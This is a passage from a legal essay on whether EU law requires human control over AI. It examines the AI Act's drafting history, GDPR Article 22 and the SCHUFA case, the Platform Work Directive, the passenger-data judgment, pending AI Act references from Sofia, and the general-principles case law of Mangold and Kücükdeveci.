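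The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. In January the presidency summarised the result for the member states in another note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). None of its fourteen headings concerns general principles. The note explains several concessions in detail but gives no reason for leaving out Article 4a, and no public explanation from a negotiator has come to light.

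A joint paper from the same month as the November notes suggests a possible motive. In it, the German, French and Italian governments (2023) opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and preferred mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. They argued that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it rather than in the technology itself. A government that held this view had reason to dislike a principle covering every AI system and foundation model. But the argument concerned rules for models, and naming it as the reason Article 4a failed would be a guess.

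### What remained in recital 27 and Article 95

Most of Article 4a's wording on human oversight is still in the Act, in the recitals. In recital 27, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* page, the legislators recalled the 2019 guidelines and listed all seven of the expert group's principles. They defined human agency and oversight in almost the same words as Parliament. Under this definition, an AI system should be a tool that serves people and respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and humans should be able to control and oversee it appropriately.

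The recital attributes this definition to the expert group, but the wording matches the Legal Affairs Committee's 2022 draft. The recital also names seven principles and defines all of them except accountability, which Article 4a had left out. Someone evidently moved the definitions from the proposed article into the recital and added accountability without defining it.

Moving the text from Parliament's Article 4a to a recital changed its legal status. The recital calls the principles "non-binding", which Article 4a did not. It also omits the best-efforts duty and the statement that Articles 8 to 15 translate the principles into requirements. Instead, it says that the principles should be reflected, when possible, in the design and use of AI models, and that they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct.

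Parliament's recital on human autonomy lost more of its content. The June 2023 version said that AI "should not substitute human autonomy". Recital 6 of the adopted Act omits that warning. It still describes AI as a human-centric technology and calls it a tool for people that should ultimately increase human well-being. The omission slightly supports the view that legislators avoided broad statements about human control, since they left out even a non-binding sentence.

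Article 95 deals with the codes of conduct. It provides for two kinds of voluntary commitment:

- Under paragraph 1, companies can apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. The maker of the forecasting software could promise an override and a stop function that follow Article 14.
- Under paragraph 2, codes can cover all AI systems and include elements of the EU's ethics guidelines, along with matters such as AI literacy and environmental sustainability. These codes should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress.

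The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, must encourage and facilitate such codes together with the member states. This duty falls on public authorities, and no company has to join a code. The supermarket chain can buy software from a supplier that has not joined one. A company that does join may acquire obligations under other laws. For example, EU consumer law can treat a trader's conduct as misleading if the trader advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it.

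The Legal Affairs Committee had proposed encouraging voluntary application of the principles to AI outside the high-risk category, and Article 95 is close to that proposal. The committee had also placed a general duty before this encouragement, which the Act does not include.

### What the omission proves

One reason to treat the omission as a refusal is that the legislators considered a general principle and adopted a law without it. Parliament itself approved that law in March 2024. The legislators were also willing to impose a duty of effort for all AI systems. Article 4, in the version adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff "to their best extent". The similar duty concerning human oversight became a non-binding recital.

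This comparison has some merit, but literacy measures are easier to describe than appropriate control. An employer can train its staff and record the training, but it would find it harder to know what control over a spam filter or a translation tool required. Negotiators could have agreed with the aim of Article 4a and still found it too vague to enforce.

People who think the principle survived can point to its definition in the recital, which is almost unchanged. They can also argue that moving the principle to a recital changed less than it seems, because Parliament had already said that it created no new obligations. On this view, legislators accepted human oversight as a value behind the whole Act and made it binding where they saw the greatest risk. The opening of recital 27 fits this view, since it describes the risk-based approach as the basis for the binding rules and then adds that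 it is important to recall the ethical guidelines.

The Court of Justice sometimes uses drafting history to interpret EU law. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a case about who may challenge EU acts, it relied on preparatory documents that explained why the drafters had chosen a particular term. The documents for Article 4a show what changed but not why. If negotiators dropped the article because it duplicated other provisions, the omission is weak evidence against human oversight as a principle, but if they wanted no oversight duty outside the high-risk list, it is strong evidence against a general requirement.

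Legislators removed the only proposed article that came near to a general duty of human oversight, and they labelled the remaining words non-binding, so the Act does not already contain such a duty. This does not show that they considered and rejected a firm duty to keep all AI under human control, because Parliament never proposed one. Its 2020 draft had a strong rule on regaining control, but only for high-risk technologies. Its 2023 proposal covered all AI systems, but it imposed only a duty of effort, whose legal effect was doubtful from the start.

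Recital 27 can still influence how a court reads an unclear passage in Article 14. If the supermarket chain argued that its recruiter oversees the ranking tool effectively even though she cannot understand its results, a judge could cite the recital's reference to human control and personal autonomy when rejecting the argument. But the judge could not use the recital to require an override for the chain's sales forecasts.

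## Laws that reserve a decision to a human

If the supermarket chain's software rejects an applicant and she wants a person to reconsider her case, she has to rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that machines make about people without human involvement. A newer law, the Platform Work Directive, is stricter but covers only people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Both laws protect human control over a decision more directly than Article 14 of the AI Act does. If EU law is moving towards a general requirement of human control, we should see signs of it in these two laws.

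### The reasons behind Article 22

The rule comes from France, where the data protection law of 1978 prohibited courts from judging a person's conduct on the basis of an automated personality profile, and prohibited authorities and companies from relying on such a profile alone. The European Commission proposed a similar rule in 1990, which became Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995. It required member states to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work.

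The legal scholar Lee Bygrave recounts the Commission's reasons in his 2001 article *Minding the Machine*. In 1990 the Commission wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that mattered to them. It feared that powerful institutions would judge them only by their "data shadow", the picture formed by their records. In 1992 it added the concern that officials may give software's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

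The rule was poorly suited to the second concern, an early description of automation bias. The Commission's fear applied more strongly to an official who always followed the software than to one who sometimes did, but the directive restricted only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could argue that any human involvement took a decision outside the rule.

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the word "solely". Article 22 allows a machine to decide alone on a matter with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person affected, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

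In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The 1995 directive mentioned arrangements for people to express their point of view, but not human intervention. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person.

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. That reading fits the basic rule but not its exceptions. Where an exception applies, the machine can issue the decision, and a human must get involved only if the affected person asks. This is closer to the corrective oversight in Article 14, except that the affected person can trigger it.

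### The credit score in SCHUFA

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide how much a formal human decision-maker matters. SCHUFA scores consumers on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was incorrect.

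SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice.

The case depended on three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It considered the second condition met because SCHUFA's automated scoring was undisputedly a form of profiling. For the third, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that calculating the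 score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it, a phrase from the German court's question.

A loan officer's signature on the refusal does not change this result, because the Court treated SCHUFA's earlier scoring as the decisive act. The Court wanted to prevent two problems that would have arisen if only the lender's refusal had counted. SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by describing its score as preparation. OQ would also have struggled to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain an automated decision and the lender generally would not have known how the score was produced.

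Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores in almost all cases. This describes the consequence fairly, but the Court did not examine what bank employees did with the scores or how long they spent on an application. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that whether the score counted as a decision depended on the German court's factual finding. The Court set no threshold, so a bank whose staff approved one in five low-scoring applicants would have a much better argument that its staff, not the agency, made the decisions.

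The judgment also matters for the supermarket chain. If the recruiter reads only 400 of the 2,000 applications, this selective review probably satisfies Article 14. But the other 1,600 people would be rejected without any human considering them individually, and recital 71 of the GDPR lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The chain would probably need one of the three exceptions for those rejections. Without one, the arrangement could comply with Article 14 and still breach the GDPR.

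In SCHUFA, the Court strengthened Article 22 in two further ways. It called the article a prohibition in principle, so companies must comply even if nobody complains. It also used recital 71 to interpret the "suitable measures" required for decisions authorised by law, and held that they must include at least a right to human intervention. Supporters of a broad reading of Article 14 can cite the second ruling as an example of the Court using a recital to give a vague provision specific content.

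The Court's reasons are less helpful to supporters of a general requirement of human control. It said Article 22 is meant to protect people against particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination, and it emphasised sound statistical methods and measures against error. It did not base the rule on a principle that humans should have authority over machines. SCHUFA is therefore strong evidence that the Court will not let companies evade a rule on automated decisions, but much weaker evidence for that principle.

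### When a human could have decided

A pending case, *Universal Versand* (C-568/25), concerns the exception for contracts. Austria's Supreme Court sets out the facts in its reference, published in Dutch as *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (Oberster Gerichtshof, 2025). Universal Versand is an Austrian mail-order company that lets customers pay by invoice or in instalments if it trusts them to pay. If a credit agency does not know a new customer, the company's system refuses these options. Otherwise it assigns green for acceptance, red for refusal or yellow for review by an employee. Customers who fail the check can still pay by credit card or PayPal.

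The Austrian consumer association VKI wants the courts to stop the practice. Universal Versand replies that losing a payment option does not significantly affect customers and that, in any case, the automated check is necessary for the contract. The lower courts ruled for the company. The appeal court considered human checks practically impossible given the number of orders and noted that online customers expect an immediate answer.

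The Supreme Court doubts that the refusal affects customers significantly, as long as they have other reasonable ways to pay. If the Court of Justice disagrees, it will have to decide whether "necessary" means that some kind of credit check must be necessary, or that a check without humans must be. The Supreme Court favours the second. It also asks whether a company can justify automated checks by its order volume and its customers' impatience, or whether it must employ enough people to do the checks, as VKI argues.

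"Practically impossible" looks like an exaggeration given the company's figures. It receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, worth an average of €650 each, or around €36 million in total. About 90% of them are on invoice or in instalments. If an employee spent three minutes on each of roughly 50,000 credit checks, the work would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time jobs. The company would need fewer employees if they checked only the refusals. Speed is a better argument for the company's claim, because even a large staff could not answer every customer within seconds at midnight.

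Article 22 protects human decisions in everyday commerce more strongly if the automation itself must be necessary, because companies then have to justify leaving humans out. If only the decision must be necessary, a company that needs to assess its customers may automate the assessment without justifying that choice, provided that a customer can ask for a human afterwards.

### Decisions about app workers

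Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831 (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), a decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being", and so must any other decision that harms the worker equally. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent, contracts or national law. The legislators explained in recital 48, also on EUR-Lex, that the rule adds to the GDPR because these decisions affect workers so seriously.

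The rule also covers self-employed couriers and drivers, but it reserves only a few decisions to a human. An app can still assign orders and set pay automatically, although a courier to whom the software gives almost no orders might argue that this amounts to suspending her account.

The directive does not define how much thought a person must give a decision for it to count as human. Suppose fraud-detection software recommends blocking 300 couriers in a day, and one employee confirms each recommendation after ten seconds. A human has formally taken every decision, but it would be odd if this satisfied a stricter law than the one applied in SCHUFA. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which discusses a different case, applies the "draws strongly" test to experts who sign reports prepared with software and concludes that the signature "proves very little". Judges could take the same view of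 the employee's confirmations.

Other duties make such rubber-stamping harder to hide. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the time a suspension takes effect. The worker can speak to a contact person at the platform and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Couriers who count as business users under the EU's platform-to-business regulation do not have this right to review. They depend on that regulation instead, and EU governments want to repeal parts of it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

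The directive also has rules on human oversight, which National Law Review describes as going further than the AI Act's. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The employees who oversee the systems need authority to override automated decisions, as they do under the AI Act, but the directive also protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing so. Article 26 does not give the supermarket chain's recruiter that protection. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change its practices and, if appropriate, stop using the system. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that breach these oversight and review duties up to the GDPR's higher limit, €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

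Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so (Human Rights Watch, *EU*, 2026), and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Until a country writes the directive into its law, its couriers generally cannot enforce Article 10(5) against a private platform, because a directive binds member states and does not by itself impose duties on companies.

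### Is there a right to a human decision?

In his 2023 paper *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany argues that international law should go further than these laws and recognize a human right to a human decision. The right would then no longer depend on data protection law, which legislators can amend.

Discrimination by a machine and conviction without a fair hearing already violate human rights. The new right would most clearly add protection where a decision breaks no other rule but no person has considered it. For example, an unemployed man might lose his benefit because he missed an appointment on the day of his daughter's funeral. The software may have applied the rule correctly to the data it had, but a human official could have recognised that the rule was not meant for this case, and would have had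 to answer for ignoring that.

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. He examines four possible justifications, mainly with decisions by public authorities in mind:

- Humans may be more accurate. But this varies from task to task, and some statistical tools predict better than the officials they would replace.
- People have an interest in taking part in a decision and hearing the reasons for it. But many human decisions offer them neither, and an authority can give people a hearing or an explanation even if it uses a machine.
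- Machines may treat people as members of groups and not as individuals. But humans also generalise from earlier cases.
- Automated decisions may harm society beyond the person concerned. But this does not justify giving every individual a claim to a human decision-maker.

Huq would instead limit machine decisions where the technology is unsuitable and give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A prediction is calibrated when its probabilities match what happens. For example, if a tool gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 100 of them should default. The remedy for a faulty credit score would be a better one, and courts could check its quality. The man who missed his appointment would gain little, since his problem comes from the rule rather than a faulty prediction.

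One reply to Huq is that accuracy is the wrong measure for some decisions. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had already made this argument about criminal justice in their 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A machine cannot meet this condition, even if it makes fewer mistakes, because unlike a human judge it could never be a defendant.

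John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, argues more cautiously in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks the debate about replacing judges with machines has focused too much on results and too little on process, including whether someone is answerable for the judgment. But he accepts that these concerns do not rule out machine judges in every context.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban propose a different remedy in their 2021 article *The Right to Contest AI*. They want people to be able to challenge an automated decision effectively, which still allows a machine to make the initial decision. Article 22 already works this way where one of its exceptions applies.

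Huq's objections are persuasive against a right that covers every decision. It is hard to see what dignity requires when a mail-order company asks a customer to pay by credit card instead of by invoice. The objections are less persuasive for criminal punishment or the loss of someone's livelihood, where it can matter that a person is answerable for the decision, whatever the result. This supports rules for particular decisions, like the one for app workers, but not a duty to keep all AI under human control. Even a universal right to a human decision would not give anyone the power to stop a system or to influence how the technology develops.

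### Current reforms in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would give companies more freedom to automate decisions. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut compliance costs for businesses, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The GDPR proposal is not yet law, and it is separate from the AI regulation that postponed Article 14.

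The Commission proposes to rewrite Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. The three permitted cases would stay the same, and the Court already treats the present text as a prohibition with exceptions, so the new form would change little by itself. The important change is to the exception for contracts, where a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have taken it.

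That would settle the main question about necessity in *Universal Versand* in favour of companies, at least for future decisions. The retailer would no longer have to explain why it could not employ more people to check its customers, but it would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract. Customers significantly affected by the decision could still obtain human intervention.

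EU governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. The changes the Society for Computers & Law lists concern parts of the GDPR other than Article 22, such as the definition of personal data and the use of sensitive data to develop AI. Talks with Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The final wording of Article 22 is therefore still open.

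The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition on significant automated decisions with a permission. An organisation can let a machine make such a decision on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided that it informs the person and allows them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

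The British Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and organisations must consider how far profiling determined the outcome when judging this. A bank could not avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve every score without thinking. But the government can define meaningful involvement by regulation, so it could lower the standard.

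These reforms are hard to reconcile with a general trend towards human control. The EU has tightened the rule for app workers, whose income can depend on one company's software. But the Commission wants to loosen the rule for contracts in general, and the UK has already loosened its own. Both the Commission's proposal and the UK reform keep the right to human intervention, which suggests that legislators still value it. However, that right lets a person challenge a significant decision after a machine has made it, whereas the prohibition that the UK has given up usually required a human to be involved beforehand.

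## The passenger data judgment and the first AI Act references

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice enforced a safeguard that legislators had written into the GDPR. Eighteen months earlier, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), it had considered the more basic question of whether a law that lets software screen every air passenger is compatible with fundamental rights. It upheld the law, partly because a person must check whatever the software finds. More recently, a court in Sofia has sent the Court of Justice questions that invoke the AI Act, one of which mentions a "right to human oversight of important decisions".

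### How the screening works

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines must send booking data for all flights between the EU and other countries to a national authority, the passenger information unit. The data include names, itineraries, contact details, means of payment and baggage. The unit may use the data only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court in July 2017 to annul the national law that implemented the directive. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains that Belgian associations can challenge a law directly, without waiting for an affected person to sue. The Constitutional Court then asked the Court of Justice ten questions, several of which concerned the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

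The Court of Justice of the EU describes a screening process with two stages. Software first compares each passenger's data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with "pre-determined criteria", which describe types of passenger, not named individuals. Another commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the Commission's explanation that the criteria serve to find criminals and terrorists whom the authorities do not yet know. To give an invented example, a criterion for drug couriers might pick out people who pay cash for a one-way ticket the day before they fly.

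A positive result at this stage is a "hit". A staff member at the unit then examines each hit individually. If they conclude that the police or another authority may need to act, the hit becomes a "match" and the unit can pass it on.

### Five wrong results out of six

Most of the software's hits were wrong. The Court cites Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human reviewers cleared at least five of every six people the software had identified. The Court considered some error unavoidable because the software works with unverified booking data and models fixed in advance. The figures do not measure how many dangerous passengers the software missed or how often the reviewers were mistaken.

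Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a law may limit fundamental rights only if the limits are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Software that wrongly flags five people for every one worth examining might well fail that test. The Court accepted the screening because it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers and because staff would filter out the errors. The Court said the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by humans.

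The directive already required this review, but the judgment makes the requirement difficult to remove. If EU legislators deleted it but kept the software, they would eliminate the Court's main reason for tolerating the error rate.

### What the reviewer must do

The Court set demanding conditions for the review. Member states must ensure that reviewers have objective criteria for judging whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also look for discrimination, and the unit may not forward a hit that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. The unit needs enough staff and equipment for this work and must document each review. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

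These conditions are stricter than Article 14 in two ways. The supermarket chain's recruiter can probably comply with Article 14 by reading a selection of applications, whereas the passenger unit must review every hit. Article 14 also requires that an overseer be able to override an output, but it does not generally require other people to prefer the overseer's judgment.

However, nobody has to review the passengers whom the software clears. If it screens a million people and flags 600, the initial assessment of the other 999,400 is entirely automated. Some of them may be dangerous, and missing one could lead to deaths. If the Court had thought that humans must make all important security judgments, it would have had to object to this, but it required human review only where the software's result could lead the authorities to act against someone.

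A passenger who suffers such action must also be able to challenge it. The authorities must explain how the criteria and programs work so that the passenger can decide whether to go to court. They need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that the Court thereby introduced a duty to notify people after a positive match. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

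### The limit on self-learning AI

The screening criteria must be "pre-determined", and the Court held that this word rules out self-learning AI that can change the assessment process, the criteria or the weight of each criterion "without human intervention or review". Suppose a system found several smugglers on flights from one city and began to treat everyone from that city as more suspicious. The unit could not use it if nobody had to approve the change. People must therefore keep control over the system's criteria as well as the individual results.

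The Court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. A human reviewer would then have little basis for assessing the match, and a passenger might be unable to prove discrimination in court. The Court linked this problem to the right to an effective judicial remedy in Article 47 of the Charter.

How much AI this excludes is debatable. Rotenberg (2022) reads the judgment as "a red line for machine learning techniques", which typically make statistical inferences about people. On a narrower reading, it excludes only systems that change themselves during use, so the unit could train a model on old cases, freeze it and have staff approve it. The narrower reading fits the Court's wording better, but a frozen model can be just as opaque, so the Court's concern about judicial remedies supports Rotenberg to some extent. On either reading,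 the exclusion starts from a word in one directive, so it does not automatically apply under laws that lack that word.

### From the Canada agreement to the Charter

The Court had already developed much of this reasoning in Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, on a planned agreement to send passenger data from the EU to Canada. EU institutions and member states can ask the Court whether such an agreement is compatible with the EU treaties before the EU concludes it. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court cites the opinion in particular for the points that automated analysis of passenger data always has some margin of error, and that the seriousness of the intrusion depends largely on the models, criteria and databases that the authorities use.

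The draft agreement with Canada already prohibited decisions that seriously harmed a passenger and were based solely on automated processing. The Court concluded in the opinion that a person had to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure against a passenger. It found the agreement incompatible with the Charter for other reasons, including the agreement's rules on sensitive data.

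In both passenger cases, the Court was interpreting a text that already called for human involvement. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) is stronger evidence that the requirement can come from fundamental rights themselves. That case concerned French software that searched phone and internet records for signs of terrorism. The EU directive at issue had no rule on human review, but the Court required a person to re-examine positive results before the authorities acted on them.

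An older case suggests that having a human make the decision is not enough. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court, refers to *Commission v Spain* (2006) in a speech on automated decision-making. Spain had refused entry or visas to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because Germany had listed them in a shared European database. The Court held that Spain should first have verified whether each man posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Officials had made the decisions, but they had relied on the database entries without assessing each man.

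### The rights behind the reasoning

The Court based most of its reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains* on privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter). It called the directive's interference with these rights "undeniably serious", because the directive subjects everyone who flies to surveillance without prior suspicion. Human review helps limit that interference to what is strictly necessary. Reviewers must look for biased results because Article 21 prohibits discrimination. The Court relied less on the right to an effective remedy, which it used mainly in the passage on self-learning AI and in the rules on explaining decisions.

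The Court's reasoning on automated screening contains nothing resembling human primacy: it does not mention human dignity or argue that people should have authority over machines as such. The broadest support the Court cited was the Charter's preamble, which refers to the need to strengthen fundamental rights in light of scientific and technological developments. A lawyer could use this to argue for new safeguards as AI becomes more capable, but each safeguard would have to protect a fundamental right.

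### A phone bill and a human judge

On 25 November 2024, the Sofia District Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret EU law in C-806/24, a case in which the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86(1) of the AI Act.

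Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, which a rejected applicant could use against the supermarket chain. It doesn't give anyone a right to have a person make or review the decision, but the Sofia court tried to derive human review from it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, many of them about termination fees. In the fifth, the Sofia court asks whether automated decisions are subject to review by "a human being, a judge". The Court of Justice could agree without recognising any principle about AI, because a judge can already examine the bill when a company sues a customer for a debt.

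The sixth question is much broader. The Sofia court asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a consumer contract uses an automated decision-making system. The court cites Article 95, but that article concerns voluntary codes of conduct, so it seems unlikely to oblige a phone company to involve a lawyer in its billing.

No decision in C-806/24 appears to have been published. In July 2025 the Sofia court made a second reference in the same dispute, C-502/25, so the first may have run into difficulties. But in May 2026 *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still described C-806/24 as pending.

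In its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2026), the Court of Justice declared the second reference, C-502/25, manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not sufficiently explained why it needed an answer or how the EU rules it cited related to the applicable Bulgarian law. The same chamber had dismissed a reference from another Sofia court under the same procedural rules in its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 8 December 2025* (2026), which concerned a dispute between Lidl and the Bulgarian tax authorities. The dismissal of C-502/25 is therefore not evidence of the Court's view of human oversight.

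### An expert's report on a road accident

The Sofia District Court's other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that a court-appointed expert used software to prepare a report, simulating a road accident from data he entered. The software's maker did not intend it for the EU market. The expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own knowledge.

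The ten questions that EU Law Radar reproduces contain the most explicit references to human oversight in any of these cases. In the third, which concerns a "principle of human oversight/verification", the Sofia court asks whether a judge may use the report only if the expert has manually verified the software's result. In the sixth, which concerns the "right to human oversight of important decisions", it asks whether it is enough that the expert reviewed the result and changed the software's default settings to fit the facts.

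The court attributes both ideas to Article 86, where neither appears, and does not mention Article 14. Its wording shows that it believes the Act contains such a right, but one district court's belief does not create that right. An answer from the Court of Justice could still matter. If it explained what a human must do before a judge can rely on a machine's result, lawyers would cite that explanation in disputes over credit scores and recruitment tools.

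Another question is whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm. EU Law Radar warns that requiring a full explanation would keep proprietary software out of court, because its makers would not disclose how it works, but accepting less would let licence agreements determine how much anyone can explain. An expert could take a middle course, for instance by repeating the simulation with other software or showing the judge how the result changes when a car's assumed speed changes.

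### Why the Court may never answer

EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending, and no later decision has been found. The Court of Justice could decide the case without discussing human oversight, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. In the justice sector, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers software meant for use by judicial authorities, or on their behalf, in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law. EU Law Radar considers the accident software outside the literal wording, since an expert is not a judicial authority, but notes that errors and bias pose the same risks whoever runs the program. One could also argue that a court-appointed expert acts on the court's behalf. The argument for high-risk status is weaker for Yettel's system, because calculating phone bills is not a listed use.

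Timing is another obstacle. Inside Global Tech pointed out that when the Sofia court sent its questions on Yettel's bills, Article 86 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In C-245/25, the Sofia court asks whether it can seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. Smith concluded in May 2026 that neither case could yet succeed on Article 86.

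DZI and Lev Ins could also settle, in which case the questions about their accident report would probably lapse, because the Court does not answer general or hypothetical questions. In *Čurilla*, its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 November 2025* (2025), the Court declined to rule because a change in circumstances had left the questions without a purpose, even though similar disputes were pending before the same national court.

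### Applying the passenger judgment elsewhere

*Ligue des droits humains* is therefore much better authority on human review than the references that mention the AI Act. Its reasoning would apply most easily to other screening by public authorities, such as software that flags benefit claimants for suspected fraud. Like the passenger software, this software could make mistakes or discriminate, and the people it flags could lose something important.

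The supermarket chain's ranking tool creates similar risks, but extending the judgment's reasoning from a public authority to a private employer needs further argument. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Some Charter rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, also apply between private parties. If another law already gave the applicant a right to human review of a rejected application, a judge could use the passenger data judgment to decide what meaningful review requires.

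The judgment gives no comparable reason to require a human check on the chain's sales forecasts. If the software orders too much milk, the chain loses money, but nobody comes under suspicion or needs a judicial remedy.

Most of the Court's reasons for having a person check every hit would also lose their force if the passenger software were almost always right and its results were easy to explain. The Court has not yet had to decide whether EU law would still require a person to have the final say in that case.

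## When a specific rule proves a general principle of EU law

The passenger data judgment does not help a lawyer who wants human control over the supermarket chain's sales forecasts, but she could argue that Article 14 is evidence of a general principle of EU law. Such principles exist even if no legislation states them. The Court has accepted such an argument about age discrimination and rejected one about minority shareholders.

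### Age discrimination

*Mangold* (C-144/04), decided by the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice on 22 November 2005, concerned a German law meant to help older people find work. Employers generally needed an objective reason to hire someone for a fixed term, but from 2003 they needed none if the worker was 52 or older. In June 2003 a lawyer, Rüdiger Helm, hired the 56-year-old Werner Mangold for eight months and gave the age rule as the only reason for the time limit. The German government called the dispute contrived because Helm had publicly argued that the law was unlawful. The Court still answered the questions referred to it because the contract was real.

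The Court accepted the law's aim but found the law went too far. It let employers keep any worker over 52, even one who had not been unemployed, on one fixed-term contract after another until retirement. Directive 2000/78, an EU law on equal treatment at work, restricted such age discrimination, but Germany had until December 2006 to implement the part on age.

The Court gave two reasons why this deadline did not protect the German law. First, a member state may not adopt measures during the implementation period that seriously compromise a directive's aim. Second, and "above all", the directive "does not itself lay down the principle of equal treatment" in employment. Citing the directive's recitals, the Court found the source of the principle in international instruments and in the constitutional traditions common to the member states. It concluded that non-discrimination on grounds of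 age was a general principle, which national courts had to apply even before the deadline.

The Court of Justice's Grand Chamber judgment of 19 January 2010 in *Kücükdeveci* (C-555/07) shows how such a principle can affect a dispute between private parties. Seda Kücükdeveci joined Swedex at 18 and lost her job after ten years. Under German law, employment before the age of 25 did not count towards the notice period, so Swedex counted only three years and gave her one month's notice instead of four.

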